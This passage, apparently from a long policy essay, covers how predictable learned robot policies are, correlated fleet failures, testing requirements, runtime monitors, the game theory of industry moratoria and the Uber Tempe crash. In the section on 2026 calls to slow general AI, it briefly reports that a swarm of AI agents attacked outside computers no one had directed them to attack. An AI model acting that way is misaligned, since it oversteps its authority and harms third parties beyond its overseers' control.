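Average scores across all the changes have the same weakness. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a policy that ranks fourth of fourteen overall on the altered tasks, yet succeeds only 9.8% of the time when the camera moves. A buyer would have to know which conditions her site has and look up the scores for those conditions.

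Failures can also cluster within the ordinary tasks. Of the 33 failures in *NF-VLA*, 11 came from two tasks with drawers, a failure rate of 11% on those two tasks compared with about 1.2% on the other 38. If a customer doesn't use this policy for tasks with drawers, the robot is more reliable and its remaining failures matter less.

These tests are poor evidence of how often robots fail at work. They take place in simulation, the testers decided how large each change should be, and *RoboSeed* warns that some kinds of change are harder than others. An arm that misses a bottle by a centimetre counts as the same failure as one that sweeps it off the table. A driverless taxi also has many more sensors and far more training data than these arms. The tests do show that a high score under one set of conditions can be almost no evidence of how a robot will perform under another. An owner faces this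 problem when she moves the cart from the hall to the yard.

### One fault in many robots

In two hypothetical fleets of 1,000 robots each, every robot has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping on any day. Both fleets average one stoppage a day, so they are equally reliable by that measure. In the first, the robots stop for separate reasons, such as a flat tyre or a dirty sensor, and more than ten would stop on the same day less than once in 250,000 years. In the second, every robot runs the same software, and on one day in 1,000 a fault in it stops them all.

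The owner needs to prepare very differently for the two fleets. If 25 operators take three minutes over each robot, they can clear the first fleet's daily stoppage soon enough to avoid complaints. The second fleet's bad day takes them two hours, and by then the stopped robots may be blocking roads or exits. That bad day is a correlated failure, in which one fault affects many robots at once because they share software or a network. The stoppages of driverless cars in San Francisco and Wuhan had common causes of this kind.

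A large fleet needs testing in ways that a single robot doesn't. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions between autonomous systems can create feedback loops, and that these may be more likely where the systems rely on machine learning. Carts that follow simple written rules can produce them too. If every cart gives way to the cart on its right, four carts that reach a crossing together will all wait for ever. Testing the carts one by one would not reveal this problem, because no individual cart has a fault.

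Buying from several makers helps only if their software is really different. RIPT-VLA, another policy that Fei and colleagues tested, comes from a different team than OpenVLA-OFT, but that team built it by training OpenVLA-OFT further. The two policies' scores differ by less than three points under each of the seven changes. If a warehouse bought both to be safe, the same change of camera would make both fail.

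Shared software also lets a company send the same correction to every robot overnight. Human drivers don't learn this way: when one learns to watch for cyclists at a bad junction, the others learn nothing. So shared software can reduce the number of failures over time, even as it makes the largest failures bigger.

### How much testing it takes

The obvious way to predict how a robot will behave is to test it many times. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so a tester needs that many trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below p. Showing that a robot arm fails less than once in 1,000 attempts therefore takes about 3,000 attempts with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure.

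Estimating the risk of rare disasters takes a very large amount of testing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how much driverless cars would need. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier. That would take a test fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at 25 miles an hour, twelve and a half years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

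A small test fleet can't produce such evidence, but a large commercial one can. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. They can do so only because Waymo already carries paying passengers in thousands of cars. A company therefore has to deploy its cars before it can find out whether deploying them was safe, and the people on the road take part in the test. Lin and colleagues described much the same difficulty, which they called the first-generation problem.

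Companies can learn about common accidents much sooner. American drivers had about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same rule a company needs only 3.9 million miles, or a week of Waymo's driving. It is hard to conclude anything about deaths from this, because a robot could have far fewer minor collisions than people do and still make a rare, severe mistake that no attentive person would make.

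Software updates weaken the evidence further. Suppose a company with 4 million miles a week changes its driving software every month. Each version then drives about 17 million miles before it is replaced. Even if nobody died, that would show only that the death rate was below one per 5.8 million miles, which is far from showing that the software is as safe as human drivers, who have one death per 92 million miles.

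Miles driven before an update still have some value as evidence. If engineers have changed one written rule, they can often work out which situations it affects and test those again. When they retrain a neural network, any of its millions of numbers may change, which may alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the update. Engineers can replay recorded drives through the new version to see whether it handles known situations. But the other drivers in a recording reacted to the old version, so if the new one brakes earlier, nobody can tell from the recording what the car behind would have done.

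Simulation gives millions of trials overnight, and the 3/p rule applies to them too, but only for the simulated world. If the simulated yard has no reversing lorries, even a billion perfect runs don't test how the robot behaves near one.

Mathematical proof can take the place of some of this testing when a program is simple. An engineer can prove that a twenty-line speed limiter never lets through a motor command above two metres a second, but can't yet prove that a large neural network will recognise every child, partly because nobody can write down in mathematics what every child looks like to a camera. Proof also has a more general limit, which Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) show in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*. They imagine a robot that must decide whether the software of a railway switch could ever send a train on to a closed track, and prove that no program can answer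 this kind of question correctly for every possible piece of software. They call their scenario artificial, and the result doesn't prevent engineers from proving things about a particular simple program.

### Robots that choose what to learn

A robot that keeps learning once it is in use is even harder to test, because it may behave differently a month after passing. The extreme case is open-ended learning, in which engineers give the robot no particular task. They reward it for finding something new or surprising, or for getting better at something, and it sets its own goals. A robot arm might discover that it can stack blocks, then that it can knock the stacks over, and practise both.

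In *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues ask how anyone could introduce such robots responsibly when designers can't know what the robots will learn. They argue that programming them with human values will not be enough, because people disagree about values and change them, and engineers may be unable to encode them fully. They conclude that some harmful incidents will always happen, and that designers should keep these within limits the public has good reason to accept.

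Van Lier and colleagues take the way people live with animals as their model. They describe animals as unpredictable in a predictable manner, because an animal's body, past learning and surroundings all limit what it can do. A dog's owner can't say what it will do next, but she knows that it can't open a locked gate and that it may chase a cat. A robot has comparable limits. For example, a four-kilogram vacuum cleaner can't lift a knife from the kitchen table, whatever it teaches itself.

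The comparison with dogs fits a robot's body better than its learning. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and breeds change slowly, whereas a robot can get new software every week. A robot's body can mislead people too. Van Lier and colleagues give the example of the humanoid Atlas, whose joints turn in ways that human joints can't, so someone standing behind it may wrongly think she is out of reach.

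Van Lier and colleagues propose four stages for introducing a robot. Developers first test the robot and make its appearance match its abilities. Experts on the intended setting then decide whether it belongs there. In the third stage, the robot learns in an organisation such as a museum or a hospital, with several people overseeing it. Private households can have it only in the fourth stage, within limits based on what went wrong earlier. At each stage, the people in charge can go back or stop. The proposal includes no experiment, does not specify how much risk is acceptable, and leaves open who would enforce the stages.

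For now the problem is small, because customers buy robots for particular jobs. Van Lier and colleagues acknowledge that this degree of autonomy is far from what industry needs. It may become more useful in homes, where designers cannot list every task in advance.

### The case that an autonomous robot can stay predictable

Engineers who favour more autonomy can accept most of these findings but reply that they concern robots in conditions nobody prepared for. In a narrow operating domain, a robot can make many decisions by itself and still be easy to predict. A sorting arm in a locked cage may choose thousands of grasps a day that no one could foresee, but it will not hit a person, because there are no people in the cage. Spazian and colleagues, though sceptical of fully autonomous weapons, found that limited autonomy in specific tasks under specific conditions could be feasible and lawful.

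Autonomy can make outcomes easier to foresee. A ship's autopilot holds its course more steadily than most sailors do, although it makes more corrections than anyone could follow. The alternative to an autonomous robot is usually a person, and people are unpredictable too, because they get tired, drunk, distracted or upset. A robot runs the same software at any hour, and engineers can put it through the same test a thousand times, which would be impractical with a human driver.

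This is right about fatigue but overstates how constant robots are. Lenses get dirty, joints wear and batteries weaken. Some learned policies, including π0, also start each movement from random numbers, so the same picture can lead to slightly different movements. People are also predictable in a way that robots are not. We can expect a driver who passed a test in Leeds to cope in York, because long experience has shown that human drivers' skill carries over. The LIBERO results are a reason not to assume the same of a learned policy.

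Learned policies are improving quickly, however. In the October 2025 tests, π0 succeeded 6.6% of the time when the arm started in a new pose. A year later, *ΔWAM* reported 96.2% for its policy, and 87.8% across all seven changes. π0's low score therefore did not show that learned policies could never cope with a new pose.

The progress is uneven. The same policy succeeds only 60.9% of the time when the camera moves and 58.4% when the objects do. In *RoboSeed*, the failure rate is about six times as high on the altered tasks (20%) as on the ordinary ones (3.25%). Better policies can handle a wider range of conditions, but their developers still discover the limits of that range when the policies fail.

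The defence of autonomy therefore succeeds only where a robot makes more of its own decisions in familiar conditions. If the cart starts to choose its own shelves in a hall it already knows, the likely failures are wasted trips and late orders, and the walls limit how bad they can get. If it goes out into the yard, its record in the hall is weak evidence of how it will behave there, even if it makes no new decisions. Wider conditions usually reduce predictability more than extra decisions do. The exception is a robot whose new decisions can do great harm within the old limits, such as a weapon that begins to choose its own targets.

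### What keeps behaviour predictable, and what it costs

The simplest way to make a robot's behaviour more predictable is to limit its operating domain. A factory that uses π0 can fix the camera to the wall and have the arm start from the same pose every time. In tests by Fei and colleagues, π0 succeeded 94% of the time under those conditions and at most 16% of the time when either one changed. The factory loses some flexibility, because staff have to restore the arrangement whenever they move the line. Similarly, a taxi company that parks its driverless cars in heavy rain loses fares when demand is high.

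Owners can also adapt the surroundings to the robot, with fences, floor markings or rules for the people who work there. Van Lier and colleagues recommend this only where the robot is the best option for the job. Otherwise, they argue, the robot's limitations create extra labour for the other people on the site, restrict how they work and put obstacles in the way of anyone with a disability.

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the robot while it works and slows or stops it when something is wrong. The simplest kind enforces a rule, such as the distance at which the cart must stop, and is short enough for engineers to test thoroughly. It limits what the learned policy can do even if nobody understands the policy. Another kind compares the camera images with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ too much.

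False alarms make it expensive to monitor a robot for danger. Suppose a monitor checks a robot cart once a minute, catches 95% of dangerous moments and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless ones. If one minute in 10,000 is dangerous, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. A cart that ran for 57 minutes between stops without the monitor will now run for about 36. If each stop takes three minutes of an operator's time, the number of carts per operator falls from 20 to 13, and the labour cost per cart-hour rises from $1.50 to about $2.30. Operators may also check alarms less carefully once they learn that nearly all are false.

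Stopping isn't always safe. A cart can safely stand still, but a car may stop on a railway crossing, and a two-legged humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the monitor was supposed to protect. Spazian and colleagues warn more generally that backup systems can make a machine more complex and encourage people to trust it too much.

Releasing robots in stages limits how many people unexpected behaviour can hurt. The owner might send ten of her 1,000 carts into the yard for ten hours a day. After 30 days without an accident they have worked 3,000 hours, so by the 3/p rule she can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below one per 1,000 hours. A fault that causes an accident once in 10,000 hours has a 74% chance of causing none during such a trial. Once all 1,000 carts are in the yard, it will cause about one accident a day. She would learn of it quickly only if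 she kept monitoring the carts after the trial.

Companies can release updates in stages too, by installing new software on 1% of their robots first. This is one of the few good protections against correlated failure. Meanwhile, the other 99% keep whatever defect the update was meant to repair. Running two different programs in one fleet would protect it for longer, but the company would have to develop and test both.

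All of these methods take time or money that a competitor may decide to save. If each of the other 990 carts would save $5 an hour in the yard, the 30-day trial costs the owner about $1.5 million in lost savings. A rival that sends out its whole fleet on the first day keeps that money, and it loses nothing by skipping the trial if its carts happen to have no serious fault.

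## Choosing what to halt, when, and on terms that competitors would keep

A halt would require every company in a market to give up savings like those the cart owner loses during her trial in the yard. She has less reason to refuse a halt if she can tell that her rivals have stopped too, and how well she can tell depends on what they have agreed to stop.

### What a halt could stop

| What stops | Who could order it | What an outsider can see | What would carry on |
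|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Funders, universities, export-control offices | Papers and public code | Secret work, and use of code already published |
| Training of learned policies | In most countries, nobody | Almost nothing | Use of policies already trained |
| Sale | Product-safety and import authorities | Catalogues and customs records | Robots that companies build for themselves |
| Fleet growth | Whoever issues the permits | Registrations | New decisions for robots already in the fleet |
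| Use in one place | The city, road authority or site owner | Whether the robots are there | Use everywhere else |
| One function, such as target selection | The armed forces, or states by treaty | Very little | The same machine with a person choosing |

A halt on research would affect the most robots in the long run, but few authorities could order one. Righetti and Boulanin (2026) point out in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* that robotics has no research rules of its own, whereas governments decide who may do certain nuclear and biological experiments, where, and whether they may publish the results. Work that roboticists have already published would also remain available after a halt. Military engineers now build on the Robot Operating System, free software that civilian researchers share. Ukrainian companies fly attack drones with Betaflight,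 a free program for steering small multi-rotor aircraft.

A general halt on research would also stop the studies that make robots safer, such as the tests that showed how badly some learned policies perform when a camera is moved. Righetti and Boulanin think closing research indiscriminately would be very damaging. They suggest that journals and code libraries screen only the riskiest material and check who requests it, as companies that make DNA to order already check their customers.

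Training is even harder to detect than research. In 2024, training OpenVLA, one of the policies in the camera tests, took two weeks on 64 processors. An inspector would have to find about eight servers among all the world's data centres. The European Union places extra duties on developers whose general AI models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, but OpenVLA's training on robot recordings took at most a four-hundredth of that.

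A halt on sales is easier to enforce, because sellers have to advertise. But Waymo sells rides and keeps its cars, and Amazon stopped supplying Kiva carts to other warehouses after it bought the company, so a ban on selling robots would have affected neither. A maker can also increase a robot's autonomy after selling it. If an authority approves the cart at step 3, where it only finds its own route, the maker can move it to step 4 with an overnight update unless the approval covers updates.

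A limit on fleet size caps the number of cars that a single fault can strand, but it also slows the collection of evidence. Waymo's fleet takes about 16 months to drive far enough for a comparison with human drivers' death rate. A fleet a tenth of the size would need 13 years.

A city can stop robots on its own streets, and anyone can see whether it has. In December 2017 San Francisco limited pavement delivery robots to nine citywide. Work continued elsewhere, and in January 2019 Starship Technologies began delivering food with more than 25 robots at one university in Virginia. A local halt protects local people but does little to slow the technology unless many places adopt it.

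A halt on one function leaves the rest of the machine unchanged, so it is easy to accept but hard to check. A drone that follows the vehicle its pilot has marked may already outline every vehicle in view. A programmer would only have to let the software choose among those vehicles to turn the drone into an autonomous weapon. Some suppliers have tried to set limits themselves. Six robot companies, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, signed an open letter calling for regulation of weapons mounted on general-purpose robots. Righetti and Boulanin welcome such efforts but call them very narrow, and suggest licences that would let a developer refuse updates to a customer who breaks the terms.

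For most robots, the most useful halt is on widening the conditions they operate in, because wider conditions usually reduce predictability more than extra decisions do. This halt is also the easiest to check, since anyone at the gate can see whether the carts have gone out into the yard. With weapons, the most useful halt is hard to check, because the most dangerous change is letting the weapon make a decision that nobody outside can observe.

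### When to stop

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission on cars in the early 1900s, which worried mainly about the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

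The cart owner faces the same dilemma on a smaller scale. Suppose again that her carts have a fault that causes an accident once every 10,000 hours in the yard. Each cart works there 300 hours a month and saves $5 an hour.

| Carts in the yard | Chance of at least one accident in a month | Average accidents in a month | Savings lost by a month's halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.3 | $15,000 |
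| 100 | 95% | 3 | $150,000 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 30 | $1.5 million |

With 10 carts, she could stop cheaply but would probably see no reason to. With 1,000, she would have plenty of reason to stop, but it would cost a hundred times as much. Her best choice would be to pause at 100 and look at the results, since by then she would almost certainly know about the fault and could still afford to act on it.

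This works only for fairly common faults. If a fault kills someone once in 10 million hours, even 1,000 carts would take almost three years on average to reveal it. An owner who waits for evidence of such a fault will get it only after she depends on the carts. By then, she may have dismissed the drivers who used to move goods across the yard and built the next hall without aisles for people.

Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply, rather than to stop every new technology early. The owner could follow this advice by renting the carts and keeping a few drivers in practice, which costs money every month but makes a late halt affordable. A city can do much the same by issuing permits that expire unless renewed.

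### What starts a halt and what ends it

A company that has just had an accident can usually find reasons why it shouldn't count, so competitors need to agree on the trigger beforehand. Suppose they accept one injury per 100,000 robot-hours. A fleet that works 300,000 hours a month at that rate will average three injuries a month, but will sometimes have more by chance. A trigger of five injuries in a month would wrongly stop this fleet about twice a year. A trigger of eight would wrongly stop it about once in seven years. It would still stop a fleet with three times the accepted rate in two months out of three.

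A trigger based on injuries gives companies a reason to hide them. Regulators can reduce this problem by getting injury figures from hospitals, police and insurers. They could also add a trigger that doesn't depend on company reports, such as one in 20 of a company's cars being stopped in the road at once.

The halt should then cover every robot that could have the same fault. If the fault is in software that three companies share, and only the company that had the accident stops, the other two fleets keep running with it. But if the cause was one company's dirty sensors, stopping all three would cost the other two money for nothing, and they would probably oppose the next halt. Because definitions of "robot" differ, it is safer to name the decisions and conditions the halt covers, as in "no cart may drive outdoors among people unless a remote operator is watching it".

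A company has to be able to meet the condition for lifting a halt while its robots are stopped. A regulator might demand proof that driverless taxis are no deadlier than human drivers, but that takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, which the company couldn't do during the halt, so the moratorium would be a permanent ban. A more workable condition would require the company to reproduce the failure that prompted the halt on a closed course, show that the repair prevents it, and then return 1% of its cars to the road for a month.

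Somebody other than the company and its rivals should judge the evidence, because the company wants the halt to end and its rivals may want it to continue. The terms also need to specify what happens if the judge misses the deadline. If the halt lapses, the company gains by withholding evidence until the deadline passes. If the halt continues, a regulator can keep robots off the road indefinitely without giving a reason.

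### Whether the other company would keep the agreement

Good terms are of little use if each company expects to gain by breaking them. Suppose two companies, A and B, have agreed not to make their robots more autonomous. The table gives their yearly profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B holds | B widens |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| A widens | 6, 1 | 3, 3 |

Widening raises A's profit from $4 million to $6 million if B holds, and from $1 million to $3 million if B widens. B faces the same payoffs, so both widen and earn $3 million each, although each would have earned $4 million if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

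A fine changes the result if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is more than $2 million. If a company that sends robots onto public streets has an 80% chance of getting caught, any fine above $2.5 million is enough. If a company that trains a policy in secret has a 5% chance of getting caught, the fine has to be over $40 million, ten times what the company earns by keeping to the halt. A small company would go bankrupt before it paid that much.

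Customers can also punish a company, but only by refusing to buy. In the two-player race in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a developer that ignores safety may be found out, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. With the profits in the table, a company that widened alone would expect to earn less than 4 if its chance of exposure was above one third. If its rival was also widening, and earned the same whether or not the first company was exposed, holding would be more profitable only if that chance was above two thirds.

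Companies usually compete for years, so each can also punish the other for breaking the agreement by ending its own restraint. Suppose they decide every quarter whether to keep the agreement, and a dollar next quarter is worth 90 cents to them now. A company that breaks it earns at a yearly rate of 6 until its rival finds out, and 3 after that. Keeping the agreement is worth more if the rival would find out within three quarters, but breaking it pays slightly better if the rival would take a year.

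*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, self-interest alone makes them slow down. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

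The first game also changes if a lone widener earns only 3, perhaps because accidents and insurance use up the rest. A company that holds then earns 4 if its rival holds and 1 if its rival widens, while a company that widens earns 3 either way. If p is the probability that the rival holds, holding earns 4p + (1 − p) on average, which is more than 3 when p is above 2/3. Neither company gains by widening if the other holds, but each may widen for fear that the other will. They need a way to show each other that they have stopped, and fines matter much less.

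Which game applies depends on how much a company would earn by widening its robots' autonomy while its rivals do not. A taxi company that removes the driver saves most of a wage per car, so the first game probably applies. A company that goes from 20 to 40 cars per remote operator saves so little that one serious accident can cancel a year's gain, so the second game is more likely. It also depends on whether rivals can copy the change within months, and whether customers blame the whole industry for one company's accident.

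Humanoid makers may face the first game even when they have few customers, because investors fund companies that appear to be ahead. China's stricter listing conditions may have weakened that incentive.

Armed forces have much more to lose by holding alone. If holding alone meant losing 20 instead of gaining 1, holding in the second game would be the better choice only if the other side was more than 96% likely to hold. Governments that sincerely prefer mutual restraint might still refuse it for this reason.

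### A race with one winner

The two-company game leaves out how many competitors there are and how much they dislike each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both in a model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

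Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. With e = 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that comes to 1 or more. The risk of disaster is 1 minus the safety level. The table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 1.

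| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that companies put more emphasis on speed when the same resources are split among more of them. China alone has more than 150 makers of humanoids, which is a bad sign for a voluntary agreement among makers.

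Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, a race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Fudenberg and Koh see secrecy as the problem instead, but the teams in their model can watch each other and retaliate, while those in Armstrong's older model choose once and can't respond to each other. An agreement should therefore let competitors verify that everyone has stopped, without necessarily showing them how good everyone's technology is.

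Armstrong and colleagues assumed that one winner takes everything, that precautions always slow a team down, and that a disaster hurts all teams equally. These assumptions don't fit the market for warehouse carts well. Several makers can sell carts at once, an accident mostly hurts the cart's maker and its customer, and a cart that stops the packing line less often may sell better. The model fits a race for a decisive weapon much better.

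### The claim that military robots are inevitable

Some defence analysts think agreements of this kind can't work for armed forces. In *20YY*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Work and Brimley (2014) wrote that the move to warfare dominated by robots was "no longer a matter of if, but only a matter of when". They left the year blank in the title to avoid arguing over the date.

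Work and Brimley based their case on cost and civilian industry. Guided weapons were spreading to more countries, crewed aircraft and soldiers were becoming more expensive, and a shrinking American force would need cheap machines to make up for its smaller size. At least 75 countries were already investing in unmanned systems. Governments had paid for most of the research behind new weapons during the Cold War, but now companies were developing the computing, batteries and AI for their own customers. Work and Brimley added that rivals could develop and test robots with less risk of detection than crewed weapons. An article on War on the Rocks, a defence website, concluded that the change would come whether or not the United States moved first.

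Work and Brimley were right about unmanned machines, as the millions of drones in Ukraine show. Their forecast is less useful as an argument against a halt, because it has no date and so can never be proved wrong, and because it groups unmanned machines with autonomous ones. In the swarm they described, machines find enemy targets but people authorise the lethal attacks. Armies could adopt much of what they described and still accept a halt on weapons that choose their own targets.

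A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. World Politics Review's *Crossing the Rubicon* notes that Work became deputy secretary of defence in May 2014, four months after the report came out. He used the post to promote autonomy and AI in the American forces. If enough officials believe their rivals can't be stopped, each country has a reason to hurry, as in the second version of the game.

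The usual counterexample to claims that a technology is inevitable comes from biology. In July 1974 a committee of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. One kind would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The other would have put genes from animal viruses, including tumour-causing viruses, into bacteria. Berg had already postponed his own similar experiment after a colleague warned that the bacteria, a species that lives in the human gut, might spread.

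The pause held, and Berg later recalled that laboratories everywhere had observed it. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, or bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health made similar precautions mandatory for the research it funded.

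The episode shows that ambitious researchers can stop even when they all want to be first. It also had several of the features that make a halt easier to keep. The request covered only particular experiments, and the halt was to last until a meeting a few months away. A scientist who cheated would have gained little, since she could hardly have published the results and claimed the credit.

Robot makers are in a very different position from biologists in 1974, when relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, many depended on the same public funder, and nobody had a product to sell. Thousands of companies now work on robots, and many earn money from them. Even the biologists found restraint harder once a product was in sight. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing to clone the rat gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified.

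The comparison with the DNA pause is weakest for weapons. While academic biologists were pausing, the Soviet Union was bringing genetic engineering into its secret weapons programme. The pause is therefore good evidence that competing researchers can sometimes stop, but it doesn't refute Work and Brimley. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a closer precedent because it concerns a weapon.

### The 2026 calls to slow general AI

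In July 2026, employees of the leading developers of general AI models, the kind behind chatbots and software agents, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement, which had 1,171 signatories in one version, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had started to help build its successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers that nobody had told them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and speed limits, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states.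 Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

Amodei also gave an answer to Collingridge's dilemma. He argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn much from current models, he argued, so a delay of a year or two would now be useful. His argument applies to robots too, since engineers could not have discovered how learned policies respond to a moved camera before such policies existed.

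Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who supported the September essay, expected research to continue at the same speed but thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would halt public use of those capabilities but not the research behind them.

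Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations sees the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that AI shares fell after the calls for restraint. The proposed remedy is evaluators who can check what a company is doing. The blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

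President Trump rejected a slowdown because the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it there. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". Beijing had some reason for suspicion, because Amodei also supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. A country has little reason to join a pause if it expects the other side to use it to stay ahead. The two governments did agree in September on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could help each learn what the other is doing.

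Slower progress in general AI would slow the development of some robots. Many learned policies start from a general model that already connects words with pictures, which developers then train on robot recordings. OpenVLA started from Meta's Llama 2 and π0 from Google's PaliGemma. Google DeepMind builds its Gemini Robotics models on its own leading model, so slower progress on that model would affect robots more directly. Robot engineers also use AI to write code and would wait longer for better tools.

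Much robot development would continue despite a slowdown. Llama 2 and PaliGemma are free to download, and a slowdown would not remove the copies people already have. Robot recordings are scarce, and the Chinese centres that collect them could keep working at full speed. The software that guides a drone through its last few hundred metres runs on a small onboard computer and does not need a frontier model. A warehouse owner does not need a better model to send her carts out into the yard, either. If investors came to expect less from chatbots, some of their money might even move to robots.

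## What happened when driverless cars were halted

Driverless cars are the closest thing to a real test of whether robots can be halted. Authorities in the United States and China have stopped them several times, against the wishes of companies that had invested billions of dollars. Each time, competitors had to decide whether to stop as well or use the chance to get ahead.

### Uber after the death in Tempe

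On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, explained in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) why neither the car nor the employee stopped in time.

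The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and a car at 45 mph can stop in about three. But the software classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist. Each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it never recognized that she was crossing. Its programmers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid it, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Uber left that braking to the operator, who was looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show.

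Uber had also removed two safeguards. It had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars interfered with each other. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They blamed the operator's distraction, Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight.

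Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. On 26 March Arizona's governor suspended its right to test in the state, without publishing any condition for restoring it. Arizona had no process for approving such tests. In May Uber closed its Arizona programme for good, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018).

Uber resumed road tests in Pittsburgh on 20 December with permission from Pennsylvania's transport department, according to *Uber resumes autonomous vehicle tests in Pittsburgh* (2018). Its cars, which had driven an 11-mile route at up to 45 mph, were now limited to a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, and each again had a crew of two. Uber had also rerun the crash in simulation with newer software, which began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is fair evidence that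 Uber had corrected this particular fault, although Uber ran the simulation itself. Stanford CIS's *Nine months after deadly crash, Uber is testing self-driving cars again* quotes the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, who was glad that Uber had asked for permission but wanted more second-guessing from a company that still professed "every confidence" in its team.

Toyota and Nvidia paused their road tests after the crash. Waymo kept testing, and in December 2018 it opened a paid taxi service in the suburbs of Phoenix, including Tempe.

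Two years after the crash, Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora. According to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020), the deal valued the unit at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion the year before. The crash was not the only reason for the sale, since the pandemic had also cut Uber's revenue (Associated Press, 2020). The work continued under Aurora. Smart Cities Dive (2020) reported that Aurora would take on the unit's 1,200 staff and that Uber would invest $400 million in Aurora. Aurora now runs driverless trucks.

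### Cruise after October 2023

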